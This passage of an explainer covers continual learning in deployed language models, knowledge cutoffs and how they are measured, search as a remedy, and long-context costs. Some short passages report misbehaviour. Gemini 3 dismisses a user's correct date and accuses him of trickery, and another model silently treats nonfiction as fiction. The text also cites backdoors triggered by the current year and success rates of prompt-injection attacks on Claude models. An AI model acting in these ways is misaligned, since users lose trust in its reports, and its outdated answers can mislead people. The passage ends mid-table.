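# Continual learning in deployed language models, and the knowledge cutoff

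## What a deployed model keeps from experience, and what it loses

Continual learning is the ability of a system to improve from new experience while keeping the abilities it already has. Large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, mostly lack it. A developer trains a model up to some date, stops changing it, and serves the same version to everyone, often for months. Using the model does not change it. Developers make up for this partly with software around the model that stores notes and partly by training the model again.

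People in the field disagree about how serious the limitation is. In 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called it a "huge huge problem" and did not expect a solution within a few years. Two months later Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said there was some evidence that the problem is easier than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the AI news site Transformer, reports all three views. Some of the disagreement probably comes from the word "learning", which some people use only for changes inside the model and others also use for changes to the software around it.

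### Training, and then a fixed model

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that controls how strongly one unit influences the next. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them little by little until the network's outputs are close to the desired ones. A model "knows" French grammar or tax law in the sense that its weights make the right outputs likely.

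Training runs in stages. In pretraining, the network predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text, and each adjustment makes the actual next token more probable. This gives the model broad knowledge, but at this stage it only continues text. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it on examples of the behavior they want, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* adds a stage called midtraining, which smooths the transition from pretraining to the later stages.

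At deployment, the developer copies the finished weights onto servers, which only read them from then on. The weights do not change when a user tells the model that it did well or got something wrong. The developer may collect the conversation and train on it later, but decides separately whether and when to do so.

There are good reasons not to update a deployed model continually. Transformer points out that if a model updated on every piece of feedback, malicious users could easily push it toward racist output, and even well-meaning users would probably make it lose much of its original training, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Updating weights often, or differently for each user, is also expensive and technically awkward.

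### The context window and the harness

A model's weights stay fixed during a conversation while the text it works from changes. The context window is the text, measured in tokens, that the model can take into account at one time, including the instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents or tool results. Several current models have windows of one to two million tokens, and two million tokens is roughly 25 novels.

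*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour et al., 2026) represents a model's behavior as π_θ(· | c), the probability of each possible output given the weights θ and the context c. With the architecture fixed, experience can therefore affect later behavior only through the context or the weights.

When a user corrects a model, the correction becomes part of the context c, which the model uses to compute every later reply in that conversation. Adapting to information in the context window without changing the weights θ is called in-context learning. A new conversation starts with the same θ and a c that does not contain the correction, so the model is exactly as likely to make the mistake as it was the first time.

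Chat products still seem to remember their users because they keep information in a separate store, which they consult much as they would a web page. The software that does this is called the harness. It also builds the model's context, runs its tools and stores its notes. A model working through a harness on a task with many steps is usually called an agent. The agent's persistent state is what the harness keeps outside the weights between sessions, such as notes, memories of a user's preferences, and "skills", which are saved procedures for a kind of job. Any part of this state affects the model only once the harness loads it into the context.

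Terminology in this area is loose. In *Continual learning for AI agents*, a post on the blog of the software company LangChain, Chase (2026) names three layers in which an agent can learn: the model, the harness and the context. He uses "context" for instructions and skills stored outside the harness's core code, which is close to persistent state. The term is clearer if it refers only to the text in the context window.

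### One formula for both kinds of learning

Zhao, Tu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Exam*, a benchmark of professional tasks, put the two routes into one line. Dropping their step numbers, it reads:

(θ′, s′) = U(θ, s, e)

Here θ is the model's weights, s is the persistent state, and e is the new experience: tool calls and their results, corrections, rewards, or training examples that somebody supplies. U is the update rule, and θ′ and s′ are the weights and state after the update. When a developer fine-tunes a model, U is a training run that changes θ. When an agent writes itself a note after finishing a job, U is a routine in the harness that changes s. A single update can change both θ and s.

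For a model with frozen weights, the formula reduces to U(θ, s, e) = (θ, s′), so only the stored state s can change. Everything such an agent has gained since its release is in that state, and deleting it restores the agent as it was at release. *RADE* (2026), a framework for safe deployment, notes the advantage that an operator can correct or delete a memory item without retraining anything. But the model's skill at writing and using notes is in θ, so it stays fixed after training. *When Memories Get Good*, a forum essay, blames this for the weakness of early memory features. To write a useful note, a model has to work out which of the information available to it comes from its context, since a new session will lack that information.

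A model may do better on a problem by spending longer on it, or by sampling twenty answers and picking the best. This can look like learning, but it leaves θ and s unchanged unless the harness stores the result. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes persistence the dividing line for the same reason. In a less common case, s includes the procedure the agent uses to decide what to record, so a change in s also changes the U that applies next time.

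For most of its history, the field studied only learning that changes the weights, θ. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed that a network trained on one task and then another could overwrite what it had learned first. Earlier that decade, Stephen Grossberg had described the general tension between being plastic enough to learn new things and stable enough to retain old ones. Work on "lifelong" learning in the 1990s, including Mark Ring's 1994 dissertation and a 1995 paper on robots by Sebastian Thrun and Tom Mitchell, set the larger goal of making earlier learning help later learning. A second route, learning without changing the weights, opened in 2020, when OpenAI's GPT-3 picked up new tasks from a few examples in its context. From 2023, agents such as Reflexion and Voyager began to save lessons and skills for later attempts. Agents that keep such notes depart from three assumptions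 that Hou and colleagues identify in the older research: that learning happens in a training stage before deployment, that the weights hold the result, and that learning occurs through gradient-based training on data from outside or gathered earlier.

An agent can improve a lot without any change to its weights, at least on tasks that resemble one another. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent with frozen weights and an external memory learned from verdicts on its work and from corrections made afterwards. Using Mistral Large, it succeeded on a single try 2.6 times as often as a baseline that could only look things up in a fixed set of documents. It also solved 22 of 84 previously unsolved tasks.

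Mirtaheri and colleagues tested both routes under the same conditions. They gave Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small open model, 109 tasks in four settings: bugs in one code repository, chores in one suite of apps, measurements in a simulated laboratory, and faulty queries to one database. The agent worked through the tasks in each setting one at a time, making sixteen parallel attempts at each. The researchers scored these attempts before the agent learned from them, so any gain had to come from earlier tasks. With nothing carried over, the agent succeeded 28.8% of the time. The best version of the harness that replayed earlier attempts in the context raised this to 49.4%. Adding weight updates by GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that favors attempts scoring above their group's average, raised it to 51.6%.

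Most of the gain therefore came from the context, and changes to the weights added about two points. Agents with replayed experience made fewer lookups because they already had the layout of the database or codebase in context, but they also often skipped inspecting and checking the task at hand. The records of the attempts suggest that GRPO added its two points by helping to restore the checking without bringing back the lookups. However, the longest stream had only 44 tasks, and the researchers chose tasks that share an environment. The result is therefore little evidence of how a model would perform over months of varied jobs, where old and new experience compete for space in the context window.

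### Four mechanisms on a time line

Experience can reach later behavior by four mechanisms, which work at very different speeds.

| Mechanism | What changes | Usual span | Who gets the lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | the text in the window | minutes to days | the current session |
| Notes, memories, skills | persistent state (s) | days to months | every session that loads them |
| Training on deployment data | weights (θ) | hours to weeks | every user of the updated model |
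| New release | weights (θ) | months | every user of the new model |

The span is how long a lesson held in context or notes normally stays in use, or how long a lesson takes to arrive through either kind of training.

The fine time scale covers learning within one task or a few days of work, and the coarse one covers learning over weeks or months, across many interactions and successive releases. Context works on the fine scale, new releases on the coarse scale, and notes on both, since an agent can use a note later the same day or months afterward.

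Training on deployment data is harder to classify. Cursor, a company that makes coding software, retrains its model Composer on what users do with it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the cycle. Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the weights, tests the new version, and deploys it if nothing important has gotten worse. This takes about five hours, which suggests learning on the fine scale, but the signal is noisy, and the team needs large batches to see any progress. The learning is spread over many users and many rounds, so a single user's afternoon has little effect on the model.

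*A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning*, a blog post written with AI help, claims that nobody yet ships true online weight updates from user data at scale. Cursor's practice also qualifies this claim. The claim holds if "online" means that each interaction changes the weights as it happens, because Cursor's weights stay fixed between versions. The post describes a slower schedule elsewhere, with further rounds of post-training every few weeks and a new base model about once a year.

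Writers on the subject often compare learning in language models with learning in the brain, where the hippocampus stores new events quickly and the cortex absorbs them slowly. The comparison is limited because a language model has a hard boundary between its context and its weights. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that in animals the learning systems overlap in time, and that changes in synapses can last from milliseconds to a lifetime. A language model lacks the middle step, in which one worker's experience gradually becomes part of that worker over days.

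### One lesson, followed from Monday to the next release

Suppose a manager tells an agent in the accounts department that the company's invoices need a second signature. The instruction enters the agent's context, so the agent reissues the morning's invoices with a second signature line and includes that line on invoices for the rest of the session. If the session runs long, the harness may replace older text with a summary to free up space, and the agent then keeps the rule only if the summary includes it.

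On Tuesday a new session begins with the same weights. If the rule wasn't saved on Monday, the agent sends out invoices with one signature and the manager has to explain again. A well-designed harness prevents this by loading a short memory every time ("invoices need a second signature") and keeping a longer document on who may sign and what to do when they are away, which the agent can open when needed. *When Memories Get Good* recommends this division because text that is always loaded takes up room in every session.

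The room for memories in the context window may be getting scarce by the next month. In the essay's invented example, the window holds a million tokens, half of them reserved for the task, and the model does ten tasks a day that each add a thousand tokens of memories. The space runs out after 50 days. The essay describes this as close to a worst case, since most memories could be short pointers to documents. Memories can also go out of date. If the company has dropped the second signature, someone has to find the line about it and delete it.

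Even if the developer trains on deployment data the way Cursor does, the rule probably wouldn't have reached the weights by then. It would be a tiny part of a signal pooled from all customers, and it would be wrong for most of them. The model might still learn a general habit, such as checking a client's approval rules before issuing an invoice. Jackson and colleagues say they are exploring versions of Composer for particular organizations, which would suit a rule like this one better.

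A few months later the developer releases a new model. It has a later knowledge cutoff (the date its training data ends), but the signature rule is internal to one company and unlikely to appear in any public text, so the new weights almost certainly do not contain it. If the harness passes on the old notes, the agent can apply the rule from its first session. *When Memories Get Good* predicts that a better model will also tidy and shorten the notes it inherits. This is plausible, though the paper's author has not tested it, and it applies only to what somebody wrote down. If the old agent worked out during one long session which suppliers tend to query their invoices, but made no note of it, that knowledge was lost when the session ended.

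## The knowledge cutoff and what it costs an agent

A new model release rarely contains one company's internal rules, but it reflects most other changes that happened before its knowledge cutoff. After that date, tax rules, prices and software libraries keep changing while the weights stay the same, so an agent that works from its weights alone relies on increasingly outdated information.

### Stated cutoffs and the age of knowledge in use

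Developers usually state a cutoff for each model, but they don't all mean the same thing by it. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic lists a training data cutoff of August 2025 and a "reliable knowledge cutoff" of May 2025. For a later model, Opus 4.7, Anthropic explained the cutoff as the date up to which the model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". According to *Re-Search* (2026), a study of how language models come up with research ideas, DeepSeek discloses only that it collected some of the data for its V4 Flash model by about May 2025.

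| Model | Stated cutoff | Release | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | May 2026 | July 2026 | 2 months |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | June 2026 | September 2026 | 3 months |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | October 2026 | 4 months |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | June 2026 | November 2026 | 5 months |
| GPT-OSS-120B | June 2024 | August 2025 | 14 months |

The Claude cutoffs come from Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5* page and its *Models overview*, a later edition of which adds Fable 5.2. Anthropic (2026) gives the release months of Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 on its Transparency Hub, and TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup drawn from vendors' announcements, gives the release date of Fable 5.2. *Re-Search* took the cutoff for GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, from OpenAI's documentation. Like GPT-OSS-120B, Google's Gemma 4 31B has a long gap, with a stated cutoff of January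 2025 and a release in 2026.

The gap is the age of the model's newest knowledge on the day of release. If the gap is g months and the model is in service for T months, the age of that knowledge rises from g to g + T months. The average is g + T/2 if people use the model evenly throughout. With a gap of 6 months and 8 months in service, the newest knowledge is 6 months old at the start, 14 at the end, and 10 on average.

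The actual age of a model's knowledge depends on how quickly users switch models. Anthropic will not retire Opus 5 before July 24, 2027, so a customer who stays with it for the year until then works with knowledge between 2 and 14 months old. Customers who switch to every new release have more recent knowledge, but not every switch updates it, because several releases can share a cutoff. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists January 2026 as the cutoff for Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. A customer who moved from Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2 in November 2026 got a better model with the same June cutoff.

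### Why knowledge often ends before the stated date

Training data covers the newest events most thinly. An event from a month before the cutoff appears in a handful of news reports, while one from three years earlier also appears in encyclopedia articles, court documents, textbooks and years of online argument. Since training makes frequent statements more probable, the model learns the older event much better. Training data also contains many old copies of pages that have since changed, and these make the model less likely to give the current version.

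In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "effective cutoff" for the date at which a model's knowledge of a particular source ends. They define it as the date of the source version that the model matches most closely. A model can therefore have one effective cutoff for Wikipedia and another for the tax code, regardless of the cutoff its developer states.

Their way of finding it relies on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens x₁ … x_N,

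perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) )

where the sum runs over all N tokens. A model that gave every actual token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. Text that resembles the training data has lower perplexity, so a model that trained on many copies of a page's 2019 version and one copy of its 2023 version should predict the 2019 wording better.

Cheng and colleagues took about 5,000 of the most heavily edited Wikipedia pages and collected a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They measured a model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of every version. Within each month, they discarded the highest and lowest 2.5% of the values, since a page sometimes becomes a redirect for a month, and averaged the rest. They then rescaled each model's averages to run from 0 to 1, which makes the curves of different models comparable without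 changing which month is lowest. The month with the lowest average perplexity is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia. Because the low point is often shallow, they advise treating the cutoff as a range of dates.

A newspaper adds new articles instead of revising old ones, so the test for it is slightly different. The team used 500 New York Times articles from each month and looked for the point where perplexity begins to rise.

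Three model families trained on a dataset called the Pile showed the expected drop in perplexity on Wikipedia versions from around March 2020, the date of the Pile's Wikipedia copy. RedPajama, however, predicted versions from mid-2019 best, even though its training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023.

To find out why, the researchers searched nearly four trillion tokens of open training data for near-copies of their test pages and matched each copy to the closest monthly version. In RedPajama's data, more than 80% of the Wikipedia text came from versions before 2023. Much of this text was in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. An archive file from 2023 can contain copies of Wikipedia pages going back to 2016, some of them on other websites. Developers run software to remove duplicates, but it missed many. In one dataset, two remaining copies differed only in spacing.

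The best evidence about the cause comes from Pythia, one of the model families trained on the Pile. The Pile includes the same copy of Wikipedia three times by design. A second version of Pythia, trained on the same data with duplicates removed, lost the sharp low point at March 2020. Its effective cutoff moved earlier, toward the old copies in the web archive. Removing duplicates can make a model's knowledge older, and repeating recent text on purpose can make it newer.

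### Later measurements

The perplexity method needs the probability of every token, so it works only on models that expose those probabilities. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, used ordinary questions instead. DeepSeek's V3 model extracted about 8,400 candidate questions from news articles published between 2021 and 2025. The researchers checked these by hand and kept 1,713 that nobody could have answered reliably before the news came out, about seven for each week. V3 also graded the tested models' answers from 0 to 2, and an algorithm searched for dates at which the average score dropped abruptly.

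Some models' scores had one clear drop close to the stated cutoff, as Grok 4's did in late 2024. Others declined in steps. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events before February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 after that. The last drop fits Anthropic's stated cutoff of January 2025, but the first came almost two years earlier. GPT-OSS-120B's scores dropped in September 2023, most of a year before its stated cutoff.

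Pęzik and colleagues suggest that a first drop like Sonnet 4's may mark the end of an initial round of pretraining, followed by updates with less data. But in their table, eleven models from nine developers have their first drop in the same two weeks of February 2023, and it seems unlikely that nine companies stopped collecting data at the same time. Some feature of the questions, or of web data that all nine use, is a more likely explanation.

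*HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) measured cutoffs for economic forecasting. Jia gave each model only a month and asked it twenty times to recall which way the market went. The effective cutoff was the last month for which the model claimed to recall an outcome in more than a tenth of its answers. Three small models kept claiming to recall outcomes but were only as accurate as chance, so Jia left their cutoffs undefined. The other models' effective cutoffs were as much as eight months earlier than the dates their vendors gave. An effective cutoff can also be later than the vendor's date: *Re-Search* cites an estimate from Jia's audit that puts DeepSeek V4 Flash's at July 2025, two months after the date DeepSeek disclosed.

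*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) uses a much simpler probe. It gives a model the words "In 1960 there", then the same words with other years, and checks whether the next word is more likely to be in the past tense ("was" or "were") or in the present or future ("is", "are" or "will"). The model's implicit present is the first year for which the past tense is less likely. Across 13 models, this year differed from the true end of the pretraining data by an average of 0.85 years, compared with 2.71 years for estimates from perplexity on Wikipedia pages. The comparison is a little unfair to the older perplexity method, because a result of 2019 can be correct for a model's knowledge of Wikipedia even if the rest of its data runs to 2023.

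The Llama 3.1 models show how much the answer depends on the test. Meta states a cutoff of December 2023 for all of them.

| Test | Model | Measured cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on Wikipedia versions | Llama 3.1 8B | May 2019 |
| News questions | Llama 3.1 8B | March 2023 |
| Verb tense after a month and year | Llama 3.1 8B | April 2023 |
| News questions (last drop) | Llama 3.1 70B | September 2023 |
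| Recall of market direction | Llama 3.1 70B | December 2023 |

The larger model retained more recent news than the smaller one, although Meta states the same cutoff for both. To find out how current an agent is on a particular subject, such as building regulations, an operator would have to test it on that subject.

### Wrong assumptions about the date

A language model has no clock, so when asked for the year, it gives one that its training made likely. Van Adrichem and colleagues studied this in OLMo 2, an open model with public training data. After pretraining, the model gave scattered answers to ten different prompts about the current year, averaging between 2011 and 2016. After supervised fine-tuning, it answered all ten with 2023, the most frequent year in the fine-tuning data. Without other information, the model would still answer 2023 in 2026.

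The usual fix is for the harness to write today's date into the context. In tests with 351 target years, an instruction giving the year changed the year the models stated in 94.6% of cases, but it changed the implicit year, which governs verb tense, in only 1.7%. Fine-tuning on text with shifted dates did little better, matching the target in one of eight models. Choosing a verb tense is very different from making an agent's decisions, so the practical effect is hard to judge. But a model can evidently give the correct date when asked and still treat last year as the future.

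In the best-known dispute with a model over the date, in November 2025, the prominent AI researcher Andrej Karpathy told Google's Gemini 3 that the year was 2025. He had been given access a day before its release. The model insisted that it was 2024 and dismissed his attempts at proof, according to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion About the Year*. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* adds that the model accused him of trickery, that its pretraining data ended in 2024, and that it had no internet connection at first. Once it could search, it accepted the date and wrote that it was suffering from "a massive case of temporal shock", as quoted in BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*.

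These reports all rely on Karpathy's own account of one conversation. In that conversation, Gemini 3 rejected the user's claims and then accepted a search result, so it did not reject all newer evidence. Trusting the search result over the user was not unreasonable, because a model without tools cannot check what a user tells it, and some users have bad motives for giving a false date. Van Adrichem and colleagues cite earlier work in which an adversary could set off hidden behavior in a model by manipulating the current year.

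The problem may matter more for agents when it is harder to notice. In the forum essay *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a newsletter writer describes using the same model to edit nonfiction about recent events in AI. Google's summary of the model's reasoning showed it treating the text as "a purely fictional scenario with 2025 as the date" and then continuing with the edit. Someone who saw only the edited text would have had no reason to suspect this.

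### Outdated interfaces, prices and rules

Suppose a team asks a coding agent running on Claude Fable 5.2 to write a program that calls Fable 5.2. The model's training data ends in June 2026 and it came out in November, so the data almost certainly lacks the documentation for its own interface. TecAdmin lists the changes from older Claude models. Fable 5.2 returns an error if a program forces it to use a particular tool, and Anthropic tells developers to leave out "temperature", a common setting that controls randomness. The price also fell, from $10 to $8 per million tokens of input and from $50 to $40 per million of output.

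An agent working from memory would probably write the request in the older style and budget for the older price. The forced tool call would fail on the first run, and the agent could then read the documentation and correct the program. The wrong price would produce no error, so it might stay in the team's budget until the first bill arrived.

Outdated rules usually cause this kind of silent error. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B indirectly whether a blood lead level of 15 micrograms per deciliter in factory workers called for action. That figure has been the European Union's limit since February 2024, shortly after the model's cutoff. The model answered from older, less protective American standards without indicating that they might be out of date. The example is imperfect because an American threshold may be right for an American factory, but the model's answer also didn't address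 which rules applied.

The cutoff can also make an agent look better than it is. Operators often test an agent on past cases, and the model may have read how those cases ended. Jia cites a 2025 audit of five systems for building trading agents. Their Sharpe ratios, which measure return relative to risk, fell by 51 to 62% once the test period moved past the model's training cutoff. An operator who judged these agents on earlier years would have expected about twice the performance they could achieve.

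### Tests with particular software versions

Researchers can test for outdated knowledge most easily in programming, because a program either runs under a given version of a library or fails. Version 2.0 of pandas, a popular Python library for working with tables, removed the `append` function, which many older programs use. A model that learned from those programs may still use it.

*GitChameleon* (2024) turned cases like this into a benchmark of 116 Python problems. Each problem specifies a library version, and the model must write code that works with it. The benchmark runs the code against tests, whereas some earlier datasets only compared the text of an answer with a reference solution. Most problems use library versions released from 2021 to 2023, and over a third use versions from 2021. NetworkX, a library for analyzing networks, appears in eight versions.

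The successor, *GitChameleon 2.0* (2025), gives the model a problem statement, some starter code and the list of required versions. Hidden tests determine whether the solution passes. A second, visible set of tests can be fed back to the model to help it debug its attempt. The benchmark compares models answering directly, models given retrieved text, agents that work in several steps, and commercial coding assistants.

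The original benchmark mostly tests versions that were already in the models' training data. When a model fails one of these problems, its training data included the right version, but the model mixed it up with others, much as RedPajama mixed old and new Wikipedia pages. A later cutoff would not necessarily help, because it adds another version to the mixture. Testing for changes that can't be in a model's training data requires either new problems after every release or invented changes. *GitChameleon* mentions another benchmark, CodeUpdateArena, that invents changes to existing libraries.

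### Search as a remedy

If the right information is not in the weights, the harness can put it into the context. The model writes a search query, the harness sends it to a search engine or a company database, and the results enter the context window. The model then answers using both its weights and the retrieved text. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, and it handles most questions that are obviously about recent events. For some technical facts, the developer provides a direct lookup. Anthropic, for example, lets a program check which settings each of its models accepts, so an agent doesn't have to rely on memory.

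Search helps only if the model recognizes when it should search. Models are poor at identifying their own cutoffs, so they can't reliably follow the natural rule of looking up anything later. When Pęzik and colleagues asked GPT-OSS-120B for its cutoff, it answered September 2021, two years before the date they measured. Such an underestimate does limited harm because the model just searches more than necessary. Llama 4 Scout made the more dangerous error of placing its cutoff too late. It gave August 2024, the same date as Meta, although its accuracy on news had collapsed by March 2024. Under the rule, it would answer questions about events between those dates from memory.

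The same study told each model to write "I don't know" if it did not know the answer. On events after each model's last measured drop, Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95% of the questions, GPT-OSS-120B 32% and the small Gemma 3 4B 13%, and they answered the rest. These are all 2025 models, and current ones may well do better. But news questions are also the easy case, because many contain a date. The question about blood lead contained no hint that its answer had recently changed, and Pęzik and colleagues warn that models with search tools can miss such questions too.

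*Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether outdated answers can be detected from the internal activity of six models. It trains a simple classifier on the activity recorded as a model begins its answer. Two more classifiers predict whether the answer is correct and whether the model is uncertain. To stop the classifier from relying on the year in the question, the study uses only questions about years after each model's cutoff. It reports that the three classifiers are independent. If that holds up, a harness that searches only when the model seems uncertain will miss many outdated answers, because a model can be sure of a fact that used to be true.

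Search results can also be out of date. TecAdmin's November roundup lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at $2 per million input tokens until the end of that month and $4 afterwards. From December on, an agent that found an article with only the first figure would underestimate the price by half.

Even good search results mostly supply facts, but an agent often needs practice. A model trained on thousands of programs that use a library has learned which functions go together and what usually breaks, while a page of documentation gives it only the functions' names. The context can also hold worked examples, and in the experiment by Mirtaheri and colleagues, agents improved by about twenty points when the harness replayed earlier attempts to them. But those attempts were the agents' own, made in the same environment, and a library that came out last month has few examples to retrieve. The problem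 is worse for agents that do AI research, because much of the relevant work is recent. Continued pretraining, which resumes a model's training on newer text, is the main way to put such practice into the weights.

### When memory and the supplied text disagree

Once newer text is in the context, the model still has to give it more weight than its own memory. Jia tested this directly by giving models a snapshot of American economic data for a given month, exactly as published at the time, and asking for eight trading ideas, each with a prediction that the market would rise or fall. In one condition, Jia attached a false date from another period to see whether the predictions would follow the data or the model's memory of that period.

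They largely followed the label. In one set of runs, with dates shifted by five and a half years, the models predicted a fall 25 percentage points more often under labels from crisis months, such as those in late 2008, than under labels from calm years. The effect was significant in all six of the 2026 models in the study, four of the five from 2025, and none of the three 2024 models that Jia could measure. The models' written reasoning also often mentioned the false year. Jia ran a smaller version of the test on government bond yields and found effects in the same direction, though the margin of error was wide for one of the three models.

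As in the Gemini 3 episode, the models relied more on their training than on what they were told, though Gemini 3 rejected the date it was given and these models accepted theirs. The likely reason for the difference is that Jia's false dates fell within the period covered by the models' training data. A label of September 2008 brings up a lot of text from training about a financial crisis, which outweighs the numbers in the context. Gemini 3 had almost nothing to recall about 2025, so it treated the date itself as wrong.

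Asking a model to ignore its memory doesn't work well either. Jia cites a 2026 experiment in which Li and colleagues told models to answer as if their knowledge had ended at an earlier date. A performance gap of 52% remained between these models and ones that lacked the later knowledge.

Developers cannot safely train models to accept whatever a search returns, because anyone can publish a web page and some people hide instructions in theirs. Anthropic uses a benchmark in which an attacker gets fifteen attempts to take control of a model through such instructions. The attacker succeeded 83.2% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5, 7.1% against Haiku 5.5 and 1.0% against Opus 5.5. A model could in principle ignore hidden commands and still accept new facts. But an agent that finds an unfamiliar tax rate on a web page has to decide whether the rate is new or the page is false, and much of what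 it knows about tax rates and trustworthy websites would predate a new rate.

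## Learning within one long task

In-context learning does not change the model's weights, so any adaptation within a task has to happen as the model computes the next token from the context.

### How a fixed model adapts

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a design built around an operation called attention. In each layer, the network computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. It then compares the newest token's query q with the key kᵢ of every token so far and mixes their values vᵢ:

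output = Σ aᵢvᵢ, where aᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d)

Here d is the length of a key, and the shares aᵢ add up to one. Training fixes the weights that produce the queries, keys and values, but the shares depend on the text. Tokens whose keys match the query closely contribute most to the output.

Suppose the context lists support requests with a company's own codes, K4 for "printer jams" and K7 for "forgotten password". The next request is "paper stuck in tray". Nothing in training linked K4 to printers, but the new request resembles the first one, so attention draws mostly on the tokens around that first request and the model answers K4. If a user then writes that paper problems now go under K5, that sentence adds its own keys and values, and the next answer changes.

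An agent fixing a bug adapts in the same way. It runs the program, reads the error, edits the code and tries again, while the harness adds each result to the context. By the tenth attempt the context holds nine failures, which usually make the model less likely to repeat them but sometimes make it more likely to. *The huge potential implications of long context inference*, an essay from the research organization Epoch AI, notes that models can rely too heavily on earlier mistakes in a long conversation, so users give up and start a new chat.

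A model's performance on a long task can depend heavily on what the harness carries forward. ARC-AGI-3 tests models on unfamiliar small games whose rules they have to work out. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 62.7% with the benchmark's standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserves the model's reasoning between requests and summarizes long conversations. The weights were the same in both runs. The first run cost $26,000 and the second $19,000, probably because the model didn't have to work out the same rules repeatedly in the second.

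In a February 2026 interview with Amodei, Patel said that his video editors learn his taste over many months, and asked when a model could do the same. He suggested that coding agents had progressed quickly because the codebase acts as their external memory, and he wasn't sure how many other jobs have one. Amodei answered that reading the codebase into the context gives the model what a new employee might take six months to learn. He later said that in-context learning is like human learning on the job, but "a little weaker and a little short term", and that a million tokens can hold days of human learning.

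### The memory cost of a long context

Recomputing the keys and values of all earlier tokens at every step would be very slow, so the server stores them in what engineers call the KV cache. Its size per token is:

2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number

The 2 is there because each token has both a key and a value. A head is one of several attention calculations that run side by side in a layer. Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head size of 128. At 2 bytes per number, each token takes 327,680 bytes, so a million tokens would take about 328 GB, compared with about 140 GB for the model's weights at the same precision. Many users can share one copy of the weights on a server, but each user's conversation needs its own cache.

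Epoch AI estimates that an office worker processes about 100,000 tokens a day. It assumes 30,000 from reading and 60,000 from six hours of thinking at the speed of speech, then rounds up the total. For a record of the worker's screen, it assumes two images a second at 250 tokens each. The table applies these figures to six months of work, or 125 eight-hour days, using the cache size from the Llama example.

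| Record of the work | Tokens per day | Tokens in six months | KV cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 100,000 | 12.5 million | 4.1 TB |
| Screen images | 14.4 million | 1.8 billion | 590 TB |

A million-token window would hold ten working days of the text, or 33 minutes of the images. Text alone probably leaves out too much of a job like video editing, where much of the skill is visual. Storing all the images takes far more tokens than necessary, since most screens barely change from one half-second to the next.

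Several designs shrink the cache. Llama 3.1 70B already uses grouped-query attention, in which 64 query heads share 8 sets of keys and values. Without it, a million tokens would take 2.6 TB. Storing each number in one byte halves the cache, usually with a small loss of precision. Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced, stores one compressed list of numbers per token and reconstructs the keys and values from it. In sliding-window attention, some layers keep only the most recent few thousand tokens. If three quarters of the layers used sliding windows and each number took one byte, the six months of text would need about half a terabyte. Other designs replace the growing cache with fast weights, a part of the network that a built-in rule rewrites as the model reads.

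Amodei called long contexts an engineering problem, and the arithmetic for text mostly supports this view. But according to Epoch AI, Google DeepMind decided against releasing a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with a 10-million-token window because it was too expensive to run. In March 2026, Willison noted that Google charged more for prompts above 200,000 tokens and OpenAI for those above 272,000, though Anthropic had just dropped its surcharge.

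### Accuracy as the context fills

A model that accepts a million tokens may still use them badly. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on texts from 8,000 to a million tokens long. It averaged each model's scores over all lengths up to 128,000 tokens, and again over all lengths up to a million, giving longer texts more weight. The typical model's overall score was 24.3% lower in the second average, while Claude Opus 4.6's was only 8.5% lower. Some of the decline came from models with shorter context windows, because the test harness cut the middle out of any text that didn't fit.

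Their retrieval test hides eight similar items in a long text and asks for a particular one. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for that model, gave results on the same type of test in September. Two other studies asked models to combine facts from many documents, for example by counting how many contracts expire in a quarter. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) supplies the table's figures for Qwen3-Next-80B, and *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) supplies those for Qwen3 Coder 480B.

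| Task | Model | Shorter texts | Longer texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find one of eight similar items | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0% (average to 128K) | 49.7% (average to 1M) |
| Find one of eight similar items | GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% (256K–512K) | 73.8% (512K–1M) |
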